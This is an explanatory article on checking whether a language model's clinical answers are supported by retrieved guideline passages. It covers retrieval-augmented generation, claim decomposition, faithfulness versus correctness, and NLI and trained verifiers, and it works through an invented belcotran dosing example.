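# Checking whether a language model's clinical answers are supported by retrieved protocols: faithfulness scores and claim-by-claim verification

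## What is checked when an answer is compared with a clinical protocol

A clinical guideline collects recommendations for diagnosing and treating a condition. National bodies and professional societies publish guidelines, and hospitals write their own, which they usually call protocols. These documents are long. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) used 300 guidelines, with a mean length of 9,611 words, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the main guideline body in the UK. Developers therefore build systems that search the guidelines and use a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) to answer clinicians' questions.

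An answer can depart from a clinical guideline and still read like one that follows it. Checking the answer means breaking it into claims, each a single statement that a reader can check on its own, and comparing every claim with the guideline's text. The model or program that makes the comparison is called the verifier. Even answers that quote their sources need this check. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable by Construction* that Claude Opus 5 attached word-for-word guideline quotes to 98.0% of its clinical claims, but that the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them.

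### Retrieval-augmented generation

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection for passages and gives them to a language model to answer from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic form in three steps.

1. **Index.** The developer converts the documents to plain text and cuts them into passages, or "chunks". An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
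2. **Retrieve.** The same embedding model turns the user's question into a vector. The system ranks the chunks by their similarity to it and keeps the top few. These are the retrieved context.
3. **Generate.** The question and the retrieved context go into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

Lewis and colleagues split the NICE guidelines at their main headings, then divided any chunk longer than 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) and merged any shorter than 200 with its neighbours, which left 10,195 chunks. They indexed the chunks with both vectors and BM25, an older method that ranks passages by shared keywords and gives rare words more weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing both kinds of index, because keywords find exact numbers and identifiers while vectors find paraphrases, and keeping headings and timestamps as metadata. I would prioritise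 this metadata for guidelines, since a heading often names the patients concerned and a date identifies the version.

The check also depends on the instructions for generating the answer. Gao and colleagues note that a developer can restrict the model to the retrieved passages or let it add information from its training. A claim that appears nowhere in the passages breaks the instructions only if the model was restricted to them, but even when the developer allows such a claim, someone still has to find a source for it.

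### Two places to make the check

The model usually writes its answer from retrieved passages. The verifier then checks whether those same passages support the answer.

The alternative is to have the model answer from memory and bring in the guideline only afterwards. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built such a system on four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines. GPT-5.4 is instructed to be specific about thresholds and not to hedge, and it writes six or seven sentences without seeing any guideline text. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into claims and judges each one against five passages retrieved for it. GPT-5.4 then rewrites whatever GPT-4.1-mini has rejected. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question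 Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, applied the same architecture to cancer guidelines.

Masimov and colleagues chose this order because when a RAG answer is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the search or the writing caused the error. Checking afterwards also allows a separate search for each claim, which is more likely to give the verifier the right passage. In ordinary RAG, one search on the question supplies the passages for the whole answer, so a side remark about monitoring may have no matching passage even though the guideline covers it. The drawback of checking afterwards is that the result reflects the model's memory, which is often out of date for a recently revised guideline.

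### What makes guideline text hard to check

The 2024 ESC guideline on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, illustrates most of the difficulties of checking an answer against a protocol. *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines* (Rienstra, Tzeis et al., 2024) summarises its rule for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Patients get points on the CHA₂DS₂-VA score for age, high blood pressure, diabetes, earlier strokes and other risk factors. The guideline recommends an anticoagulant at 2 points or more and recommends considering one at 1 point.

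A claim that gives the numeric threshold for firm advice as "1 or more" differs from the guideline by one digit, but it changes the advice for a whole group of patients. A verifier that responds mainly to shared topic and vocabulary will rate the two sentences as nearly identical.

**Conditions on population** are easier to lose. The guideline's preferred type of anticoagulant is unsuitable for patients with a mechanical heart valve or moderate to severe mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), so a claim that leaves out this exception is too broad. The condition may also be missing from the retrieved passage. NICE's *Writing recommendations* says that guideline writers need not repeat the patient group in each successive recommendation unless it changes, so a chunk that starts at the third recommendation may not name the group. Lists of criteria are similarly easy to get wrong, because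 a single "and" or "or" determines whether a patient must meet all of them or just one.

The comparison also covers **graded wording**. ESC guidelines attach a class to each recommendation, and the phrasing follows the class. The *2025 Thai guideline for the diagnosis and management of atrial fibrillation* sets out the same scheme in full: class I "is recommended", class IIa "should be considered", class IIb "may be considered", class III "is not recommended". Medicom, a publisher of medical conference reports, gives the anticoagulant advice as class I at a score of 2 or more and class IIa for the next group. NICE marks strength with verbs, using "offer" for a strong recommendation and "consider" for a weak one. Swapping "should be considered" and "is recommended" is an error in a guideline, although the two are close enough to pass for paraphrases in everyday English. Masimov and colleagues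 use this swap to illustrate what they call a strength error.

The **level of evidence** is a separate scale from the class of recommendation. *A Guideline for Guidelines* lists the ESC's levels: A for multiple randomised trials or meta-analyses, B for a single randomised trial or large non-randomised studies, and C for expert opinion, small studies and registries. A strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence. For example, according to the review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, the ESC adopted the new stroke score on expert consensus (level C), yet the score is now used to decide who gets a class I recommendation. NICE's *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline* also treats a recommendation's strength as conceptually different from the quality of its evidence, although strength takes quality into account. A claim that a recommendation is "strongly supported by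 trials" because it is class I therefore confuses the two scales.

Much of this information is in tables. The *2024 ESC Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation* (Van Gelder, Rienstra and colleagues, 2024) give their recommendations in numbered tables, each with a matching evidence table. Software that extracts text from a PDF can easily lose the link between a class label and the sentence it belongs to. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025), which used German stroke and carotid artery guidelines, lists unreadable tables among the causes of wrong answers. Masimov and colleagues avoided the problem by encoding every table by hand and comparing it with the PDF, which is reliable but slow.

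Finally, guidelines change between versions. The ESC aims to revise its atrial fibrillation guideline every four years, with interim updates every two. The 2024 revision removed female sex from the stroke score. Rienstra and colleagues report that it also shortened the limit for early cardioversion (restoring a normal rhythm with drugs or an electric shock) from 48 hours after the arrhythmia began to 24. An answer that gives 48 hours is now wrong but was right under the old version, so a verdict means little unless the record shows which version the verifier used.

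### Faithfulness and correctness

The version problem shows the difference between faithfulness and correctness. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved context supports. *Faithfulness*, a page in the documentation of the widely used evaluation library Ragas, defines it the same way. Correctness is whether a claim is true and clinically right, whatever the retrieved context contains. A claim can therefore be supported by the context but wrong, or right but unsupported.

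| | Clinically correct | Clinically wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Context supports the claim** | Context: the 2024 guideline recommends an anticoagulant at a score of 2 or more. Claim: the same. | Context: a superseded guideline with a 48-hour limit for early cardioversion. Claim: the limit is 48 hours. |
| **Context does not support the claim** | Context: a NICE recommendation to offer a drug, with no dose. Claim: the drug's standard dose, stated correctly. | Context: an atrial high-rate episode (a fast rhythm that an implanted device records) starts at 170 beats per minute. Claim: it starts at 175. |

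The top right cell is the dangerous one, because the claim comes with a genuine source. An old document is only one reason a claim can fall in this cell. In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. A poorly chosen passage can support this claim by not mentioning Reye's syndrome, the rare and serious illness that makes aspirin unsuitable for these children. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* states more generally that retrieval alone does not ensure clinical correctness.

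Many statements fall in the bottom left cell because no guideline covers everything. NICE usually leaves doses, monitoring and contraindications to the British National Formulary, the UK's standard reference on medicines. A system that holds only NICE guidelines will therefore fail to find support for many correct statements about doses.

Faithfulness and correctness also need different judges. Checking faithfulness means comparing two pieces of text, so a program can attempt it. To assess correctness, Vach and colleagues had a neuroradiologist and a neurologist rate each answer on whether a clinician who followed it would make appropriate decisions. Such expert review is expensive, which explains much of the appeal of faithfulness as a measure. But a faithfulness check does not test the retrieved text itself, so an answer that repeats a fault in that text can still pass.

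### Three verdicts and a running example

For each claim the verifier returns one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the retrieved context implies the claim.
- **Contradicted:** the retrieved context conflicts with the claim.
- **Not found:** the retrieved context does neither.

Masimov and colleagues label claims "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable", while Ji and colleagues use "entail", "contradict" and "neutral". Ragas records only a yes or no for whether the context supports the claim, so contradicted claims and claims not found in the context both get "no".

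The following example is invented, and belcotran is a fictional drug. Its dose depends on creatinine clearance, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood. The retrieved context is the whole of a short hospital protocol:

> **Belcotran for adults with reduced kidney function.** Version 2, 1 March 2026.
>
> 1. Measure creatinine clearance before the first dose and every 3 months during treatment.
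> 2. Creatinine clearance of 30 mL/min or more: give the full dose, 100 mg twice daily.
> 3. Creatinine clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min: give a half dose, 50 mg twice daily.
> 4. Creatinine clearance below 15 mL/min: do not give belcotran.

A clinician asks what dose to give an adult whose creatinine clearance is 20 mL/min. The system answers:

> An adult with a creatinine clearance of 20 mL/min should take a half dose of belcotran, 50 mg twice daily. The full dose of 100 mg twice daily is for adults with a clearance of 25 mL/min or more, and adults with a clearance below 15 mL/min should not take the drug. Creatinine clearance should be measured before the first dose and every 3 months during treatment. Belcotran should be taken with food.

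The answer yields eight claims:

| No. | Claim | Verdict | Protocol line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An adult with a creatinine clearance of 20 mL/min should take a half dose of belcotran. | Supported | 3 |
| 2 | The half dose of belcotran is 50 mg twice daily. | Supported | 3 |
| 3 | The full dose of belcotran is 100 mg twice daily. | Supported | 2 |
| 4 | The full dose of belcotran is for adults with a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min or more. | Contradicted | 2 and 3 |
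| 5 | Adults with a creatinine clearance below 15 mL/min should not take belcotran. | Supported | 4 |
| 6 | Creatinine clearance should be measured before the first dose of belcotran. | Supported | 1 |
| 7 | Creatinine clearance should be measured every 3 months during treatment with belcotran. | Supported | 1 |
| 8 | Belcotran should be taken with food. | Not found | None |

The answer gives the right dose for the patient in question. Claim 4 needs correcting because it would harm a different patient: someone with a clearance of 27 mL/min would get twice the dose that the protocol allows. Claim 8 may well be true, since manufacturers' leaflets often include advice about food, but it needs looking up because the protocol neither confirms nor contradicts it.

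Many writers use "hallucination" both for claims that the protocol contradicts and for claims not found in it, but definitions vary. Surveys that Masimov and colleagues cite distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict a given source, from extrinsic ones, which no source supports. Gao and colleagues use the word for any content that the retrieved context does not support, and by that definition the belcotran answer contains two. Ji and colleagues count only contradicted claims in their "hallucination rate", which gives one in eight for this answer. Zhang and colleagues define a hallucination as a factually incorrect statement, so claim 8 would count only if its advice about food were false, which a comparison with the protocol cannot establish. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things. The terms "contradicted" and "not found" avoid this ambiguity,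 and "unsupported" covers both.

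## Splitting an answer into separate claims

The belcotran answer has four sentences, but the table of verdicts lists eight claims. A program called the decomposer turns sentences into claims. It is usually a language model with a prompt and a few worked examples. The decomposer doesn't use the protocol, but it can change the result because the verifier checks only the claims that the decomposer produces.

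### From four sentences to eight claims

Most decomposers carry out some version of these four steps.

1. **Split the answer into sentences.** Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, use fixed rules for this. They first strip out bullets, headings and citation marks, then number the sentences so that each claim can point back to its origin. The belcotran answer gives four.
2. **Drop whatever has nothing to check.** All four belcotran sentences stay. An opening such as "Kidney problems can be worrying" would go. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, class such sympathy as unverifiable, along with narrative like "I spoke with your doctor", because no reference text could confirm it.
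3. **Divide compound statements.** The first sentence gives two claims (which dose, and how much that is), the second gives three, the third two and the last one.
4. **Restore what the claims have lost.** "The drug" becomes "belcotran" and "a clearance" becomes "a creatinine clearance". The two claims about measurement gain the drug's name, since "the first dose" alone could be a dose of anything.

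Methods differ in whether they restore context before or after splitting a sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) restores context first, then has the model write down how the parts of the sentence relate, and then splits it. This order seems safer for guidelines, because a condition stated once at the start can then be included in every claim.

Claimify, the decomposer in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), identifies sentences that remain ambiguous even in context. An example would be "Halve the dose if clearance is below 30 or the patient is over 80 and frail", because "frail" could apply to both groups or only to patients over 80. A person should review these sentences, since a clinician could misread them too.

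Simple rules can check the third and fourth steps. *CREDENCE* (2026) parses the grammar of each claim and flags any that still contain certain kinds of second clause. These include adverbial clauses, so the rule would flag a condition such as "if creatinine clearance is below 15 mL/min". A version for guidelines has to exempt conditions, or it will flag correct recommendations as needing further splitting. *CREDENCE* also replaces pronouns with names, so that "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" becomes a claim about Albert Einstein.

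### FActScore and the forms a claim can take

Splitting an answer into separate claims became standard with FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 to measure the accuracy of biographies written by language models. A language model breaks each sentence into "atomic facts", the smallest statements that still make sense, and a verifier compares each one with passages from a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of these facts that the source supports (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024, *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*).

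Biographies are easy to split into separate claims, because a statement like "Michael Collins was a pilot" is true or false on its own. Medical answers are harder to split because they are full of advice and hypotheticals. Huang and colleagues ran the FActScore prompt on chatbot answers to medical questions from Reddit, and two annotators labelled the claims from three of the answers. They found 14 of the 75 claims valid. The researchers' own prompt, which includes eight medical examples, gave 28 valid claims out of 39. The difference is large, although three answers are a very small sample.

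**Free-text claims** like these are the usual form. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) and Ji and colleagues' MedRAGChecker instead use **triples** of subject, predicate and object, such as (vitamin B12 deficiency, increases, homocysteine levels). A program can look up a triple in a knowledge graph, a database of relations between things such as genes, drugs and diseases. However, a triple has little room for qualifiers. One source sentence in *TripleCheck* describes a protein that represses another, RhoA, "in response to SRC activation". The method produces two triples from it: the protein inhibits RhoA, and SRC activation induces the protein. A verifier given only the first triple has no information about when the repression happens. Splitting could likewise separate a belcotran dose from the creatinine clearance it applies to.

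Checking **whole sentences** requires no decomposer after the first step and keeps every condition with its claim, but one verdict then covers several statements. The second belcotran sentence would fail because its threshold is wrong, even though its dose and warning are correct. Only two of the four sentences would pass, so the answer would score 50% by sentences, compared with 75% by claims.

A developer can also label each claim by type. *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits reference texts on tumours into 5,133 claims of seven types, including diagnostic, prognostic and therapeutic. Its prompt divides compound sentences but keeps numbers exactly as written, which is also a sensible rule for doses.

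For questions about a protocol, the most useful division is between guideline facts and patient-specific claims. Claim 1 of the belcotran answer is patient-specific. A clearance of 20 mL/min does not appear in the protocol, so the verifier has to recognize that it falls within the range in line 3. If the answer had also stated that the patient's clearance was 20, the verifier would have to check that claim against the clinician's question or the patient's record rather than the protocol.

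Iqbal and colleagues labelled 2,524 statements from medical answers twice, once as general medical statements and once for the patient or question at hand. The two labels differed for 124 statements (4.9%). More statements were labelled false on the general reading (13.6%) than on the specific one (10.5%), so most of the 124 must have been wrong in general but right for the case. For example, "The dose is 50 mg twice daily" is right for a patient with a clearance of 20 but not for every patient. A verifier can easily give the wrong verdict if its input doesn't specify which type of claim it is checking.

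### Conditions, negations and claims that nobody made

A recommendation usually joins a condition to an action, and a claim must keep both. Suppose the system answers another question with "If creatinine clearance is 30 mL/min or more, the dose of belcotran is 100 mg twice daily", which line 2 of the protocol supports. If the decomposer cuts the condition, the claim becomes "The dose of belcotran is 100 mg twice daily", which lines 3 and 4 contradict. The audit then records a dangerous error, although the answer was correct. A lenient verifier might instead match the shortened claim to line 2 and pass it, so the verdict would depend on which verifier the auditor chose.

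The same cut can hide a real error. Without its threshold of 25 mL/min, claim 4 only repeats the full dose in claim 3, which the protocol supports. If the decomposer drops claim 4 as a duplicate, the one statement that could harm a patient disappears, and the score rises from 6 out of 8 to 6 out of 7.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows how splitting a sentence can both drop a condition and invent claims. In the original sentence, the patient may be sent to a specialist, but only if the tests are of an unusual kind. The FActScore prompt turned this into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and an unnamed "they" may recommend a specialist. The first two state as fact what was only a condition in the answer, and the third omits that condition. In the three labelled answers, 23% of the FActScore prompt's claims were incomplete in this way and 9% were invented. With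 the medical prompt, 10% were incomplete and 3% were invented.

**Negation** can be dropped or separated from what it negates when the two are in different sentences. One Yahoo! answer in the same study mentions laxatives as a way to lose weight quickly and then says "however do not recommend". The FActScore prompt produced the claim "The recommendation is not being made", which is useless because it doesn't identify the recommendation. The medical prompt produced a claim that using laxatives "is mentioned as a method for weight loss" and omitted the warning. Protocols contain many sentences where this kind of error would matter more. For example, cutting the condition from "Do not give the full dose if clearance is below 30 mL/min" leaves a ban on the full dose for everyone.

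**Missed claims** are harder to notice because nothing on the list looks wrong. VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts only statements it classes as verifiable, returned no claims for 44 of the 300 Reddit answers, although the researchers assumed that every answer contained at least one. If a decomposer skips a false statement, the score is as high as if the model had never written it.

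### Keeping related statements together

One way to avoid losing conditions is to use larger units. Iqbal and colleagues started with 5,755 atomic claims from 276 medical answers. Physicians had already labelled each claim true or false. Annotators then grouped the claims into the 2,524 statements mentioned above, which the paper calls snippets. If a reader could not check a claim on its own, the annotators merged it with the claims that supplied the missing information.

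One answer in the data says that clozapine, an antipsychotic, is generally for patients in whom at least two earlier drugs have failed. Two further claims specify that one of those drugs must have been a conventional antipsychotic and the other a second-generation one. The annotators merged all three claims into one. They kept claims separate when each could be checked alone, and they separated an isolated false claim from the true claims around it so that it would not be overlooked.

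The researchers then used an F1 score to measure how well language models could find the false statements. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged statements that are false with the share of false statements that are flagged. For causal and conditional chains, GPT-5.4 scored 0.304 on atomic claims and 0.387 on snippets. Clearer wording explained about a quarter of that gain, and grouping the rest.

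These verifiers had no guideline to check against, so the size of the gain may be different when claims are compared with retrieved passages. The gain also depended on a strong verifier. When a program grouped the claims instead of people, GPT-5.4 still did better than it had on atomic claims, but four of the other five verifiers did worse.

Other systems split the sentence but record how the pieces are related. *TRUST Agents* (2026) has the model write a logical formula that connects the claims, including "if–then" relations, and treats the whole statement as one claim when the split fails. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a variant in which the verifier checks each piece again with the full original claim beside it. Either method would preserve the link between "clearance of 30 mL/min or more" and "100 mg twice daily" when they are split into separate items.

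Adding too much context can make a claim harder to verify. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes two criteria for a good claim. It should mean the same thing alone as it did in the answer (decontextuality), and it should contain as little added information as that requires (minimality). In the paper's example, a claim about a medal won by Ann Jansson needs the words "the Swedish footballer" to identify her. If the claim also gives her birth date, a source that confirms the medal but omits the date no longer supports the whole claim.

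They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. Verdicts were right for 68.7% of atomic claims and 74.7% of claims rewritten to meet both criteria. A simpler rewriting prompt reached 76.2%. But in a hand check of 25 claims, it had added too much detail to 56% of them, compared with 24% for the more careful method. In a separate experiment, between 1.7% and 9.6% of claims were no longer supported because rewriting had added an unnecessary detail.

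The same problem could occur in the belcotran answer. If the decomposer expands claim 6 to "Creatinine clearance should be measured before the first dose of belcotran, which should be taken with food", the added advice about food makes a supported claim unsupported. The claim should include the drug's name and any condition on the patient, but not advice from elsewhere in the answer.

### How claim size changes the score

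Even a decomposer that makes no mistakes can change the score by splitting the answer into smaller claims. Claims 2 and 3 of the belcotran answer each give an amount and a frequency. Splitting them produces four claims: the half dose is 50 mg, the half dose is for twice-daily use, the full dose is 100 mg, and the full dose is for twice-daily use. The protocol supports all four, so the answer now has 8 supported claims out of 10 instead of 6 out of 8. Its score rises from 75% to 80%, although its wording is the same. The same answer scores 50% at the sentence level.

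Wanner and colleagues ran seven decomposition methods on the same set of biographies, in which each of 12 language models had written about 500 people. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%.

Most of that range comes from one method, which relied on a grammatical parser and produced claims such as "Rights are civil". The other six scored between 33.0% and 35.3%. The methods that produced the fewest and the most claims both scored 33.0%, so splitting answers more finely does not generally raise scores. It raises them when the supported statements split more easily than the unsupported ones, as in the belcotran example. This effect can average out over thousands of biographies, but is less likely to do so over one answer or a small audit.

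Medical answers gave larger differences. Huang and colleagues compared three decomposers on the 300 Reddit answers, which a language model had written by expanding doctors' replies:

| Decomposer | Claims per answer | Score against the doctor's reply | Score against medical texts | Score from GPT-4o's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 80.9% | 45.3% | 32.0% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 93.4% | 63.0% | 70.5% |
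| VeriScore | 3.9 | 94.4% | 65.2% | 81.9% |

The comparison with the doctor's reply is the closest to a faithfulness check, because the verifier had a specific text that the answer was supposed to follow. In that comparison, changing the decomposer changed the score by up to 13 points. The 50-point gap in the last column mostly reflects invalid claims, which GPT-4o tended to reject. VeriScore's high figures exclude the 44 answers in which it found no claims. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if the same decomposer, with the same prompt and model, produced both sets of claims.

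Splitting does not always make verdicts more accurate. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared verdicts on whole texts with verdicts combined from smaller claims. On a set of statements from Wikipedia, splitting with the FActScore method raised the balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts) of a weak verifier, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%.

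They explain this as a trade-off. Splitting helps when

A(small) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e),

where A is the verifier's accuracy on small claims or on the whole text, e is the error from one search for evidence, and E is the combined error from splitting the text and searching for every piece. Suppose that e is 5%. For a weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 80% on whole texts to 90% on small claims, splitting pays as long as E stays below about 16%. A strong verifier that goes from 90% to 92% can afford only about 7%. These figures are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately, but their formula fits the results from medicine, where the strongest verifier gained most from having claims put back together.

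Several other studies also found that splitting does not always help. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced that verifier, found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance, at two to four times the cost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the claim size produced by a standard decomposer was not the one at which verifiers performed best, and trained a small model to adjust the size. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each piece came with its own matching evidence. Ordinary RAG does not provide this, because one search supplies the passages for every claim.

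Most of these experiments asked for one verdict on a whole statement or text. An audit of clinical answers also has to identify which statement is wrong, and a single verdict on the belcotran answer would not direct a reviewer to the threshold of 25 mL/min. A reasonable compromise is to split the answer into recommendations and keep each one whole, with its population, condition, action and dose.

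### Testing a decomposer

A decomposer should be tested separately before anyone trusts scores that depend on it. The first property to test is **coverage**, which is whether every checkable statement in the answer appears in some claim. The number of claims is not a good measure of coverage. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT usually produced more, but it may only have split the sentences more finely. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* measures coverage of both whole sentences and the elements within them. For guideline answers, the elements worth listing by hand are numbers with their units, patient groups, conditions, negations and the strength of the recommendation.

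**Fidelity** means that the answer makes each extracted claim. Wanner and colleagues test it by giving the verifier the original sentence instead of the outside source, and they recommend discarding any claim the sentence does not support. This filter removes invented claims with little effort, but it cannot recover claims the decomposer missed. Their quality measure, DecompScore, is the number of supported claims per text, and higher is better. On guideline text, splitting a dose into an amount and a frequency would raise the score.

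The third property is **independence**, which means that a claim keeps its meaning when read without the rest of the answer. One way to test this is to run the verifier twice, first on the claim alone and then with the question and full answer added only to help interpret the claim. If the verdict changes, the claim has probably lost some of its meaning. Iqbal and colleagues use the second setup and instruct the verifier not to treat the answer as evidence.

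*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. Only one claim misrepresented its response, and 13 (3.2%) needed surrounding text to make sense. But the responses were biographies and texts on science and geography, so a hospital should repeat the check on its own answers.

Repeated claims also need attention because each repeat counts again in the score. *CREDENCE* flags two claims as repeats when the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.92 (identical vectors score 1). Two claims with different thresholds, such as 25 and 30 mL/min, could easily score that high, so a program should compare the numbers before it deletes either claim.

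When a test finds faults, the decomposer can often repair them. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o list the errors in a set of claims, then used the list to revise them. On one set of general-knowledge answers, this raised the balanced accuracy of the FActScore method from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% that the same verifier reached without splitting.

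## Judging whether a passage supports a claim

The verifier checks the decomposer's claims one at a time. It takes a claim and one or more passages and returns a verdict, usually with a probability and sometimes with a short reason.

The clinician's question can help in judging a claim because it may give the patient's age or test results. Zhang and colleagues include it when a language model judges claims, but instruct the model to use it only to interpret the claim, never as evidence. Under their rules, a contradiction on one point outweighs support on the others. When the choice between two verdicts is unclear, the model must give the one less favorable to the claim.

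The prompt that Ji and colleagues wrote for MedRAGChecker is less thorough. It counts a claim as entailed if at least one passage explicitly supports it, and as contradicted if at least one states the opposite. If the search returns both the 2024 ESC guideline on atrial fibrillation and the version it replaced, a claim that the limit for early cardioversion is 48 hours fits both definitions. Removing superseded guidelines from the index avoids this problem.

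Some verifiers use more than three verdicts. Med-V1 (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a small verifier from the US National Library of Medicine, rates support on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement. It rated a claim that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress as "partial agreement" because the source covered only two of them. When the researchers compared Med-V1 with datasets that have three verdicts, they counted partial agreement as support. An audit of dosing advice should count it as unsupported, because the missing part may be the threshold.

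### Choosing the evidence

The simplest choice is to give the verifier every passage the model had when it wrote the answer, which matches the definition of faithfulness. Running a new search for each claim changes what the verdict means. For example, a search of all the hospital's documents might find a leaflet confirming that belcotran should be taken with food. Claim 8 would then be supported by a hospital document, but still not by the retrieved context. An audit can record both verdicts, but only the one on the retrieved context belongs in a faithfulness score.

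A new search can also make verdicts less accurate. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested this on 1,752 health claims from five fact-checking datasets. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, which gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones.

| Evidence given with the claim | Biomedical classifiers | General language models |
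|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.331 |
| Abstracts from a new PubMed search | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| The dataset's own reference evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

Both kinds of model could use good evidence, but the search seldom found it. For claims with a known source article, the search ranked that article in its top ten only 22% of the time. The search results did the most harm on public health claims, whose evidence is often in news or policy documents rather than abstracts, but they helped with claims drawn from research papers. A hospital searching its own protocols is closer to the research-paper case, although a passage about the same drug in children could still mislead a verifier.

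The top row of the table is also a reason for caution, because classifiers that saw no evidence did fairly well and must have picked up clues from the wording of the claims. Ji and colleagues ran their own checker without any passages, and it still judged 23% to 33% of claims supported for the three main models they tested. They treat this as a measure of the knowledge stored in the model. As judgments of faithfulness, though, all of those verdicts are wrong, because there was no passage to support the claims. Anyone choosing a verifier can repeat this test in an afternoon.

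### Natural language inference models

The oldest type of verifier comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how two texts relate. A premise entails a hypothesis if a careful reader who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. This is looser than logical proof, because the reader may use ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that 20 lies between 15 and 29. To check an answer, the verifier takes the passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. It returns probabilities for "entail", "contradict" and "neutral", which correspond to supported, contradicted and not found.

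A passage can entail a claim without the claim entailing the passage, whereas a similarity score is the same in both directions. For example, "Adults with a creatinine clearance below 15 mL/min should not take belcotran" entails that an adult with a clearance of 10 mL/min should not take it, but the statement about a clearance of 10 does not entail the general rule.

NLI models are small and fast, but most were trained on everyday sentences, which hurts their performance on scientific claims. González and colleagues compared models on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. A general NLI model had an F1 of 0.40, while a version with extra training on MedNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on clinical notes, had 0.74. The researchers' own pipeline, which uses GPT-4.1, had 0.70.

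Deka and Singh used four NLI models to test whether reference evidence entailed the same set of evidence texts written by language models. The four models classified 67%, 52%, 25% and 8% of the texts as entailed, with the two highest figures coming from the models trained on MedNLI. The texts were longer than single claims, which makes the task harder, but the range is so wide that an NLI-based score means little unless the model is named.

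### Small trained checkers

MiniCheck and its successors are trained specifically to compare claims with documents, often on artificial examples. Their usual benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported. It covers news, meetings, Wikipedia and answers to general questions, but no clinical guidelines.

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write brief reasoning before its verdict. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 78.1%, compared with 77.4% for a version of MiniCheck seven times its size. Without the reasoning, its accuracy fell to 57.5%. On SciFact, the new model reached 64.7% while MiniCheck scored 50.0%, which is no better than chance, so a good score on general text is weak evidence of good performance on medical text.

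In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which choose from a fixed list and give a probability, but write no text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that these models held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact on 15 November 2026, with scores from 78.5% to 79.5%. The leader, Nimble, comes from the company that publishes the larger MiniCheck. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines three models, scored 79.51%, give or take about a point, so the ranking of the top models means very little. Scores on the benchmark have risen about two points since MiniCheck.

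Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Jin and colleagues asked three annotators with biomedical training to rate 100 claims against abstracts, then had them discuss their disagreements. Even after the five ratings were grouped into three verdicts, the annotators' first answers matched the agreed verdicts on only 73, 75 and 78 of the claims.

This may also be why verifiers get similar scores on biomedical benchmarks. Jin and colleagues tested Med-V1 on 14,274 pairs of claims and articles from five datasets: SciFact, HealthVer, MedAESQA, PubMedQA and BioASQ. Med-V1, which has three billion parameters, averaged about 73% accuracy, while much larger models, including GPT-5, ranged from 72% to 74%. Models of Med-V1's size without the specialised training scored 51%. Specialised training can therefore make up for smaller size on these datasets, but even the best verifiers disagree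 with the labels on about one claim in four.

### General language models as judges

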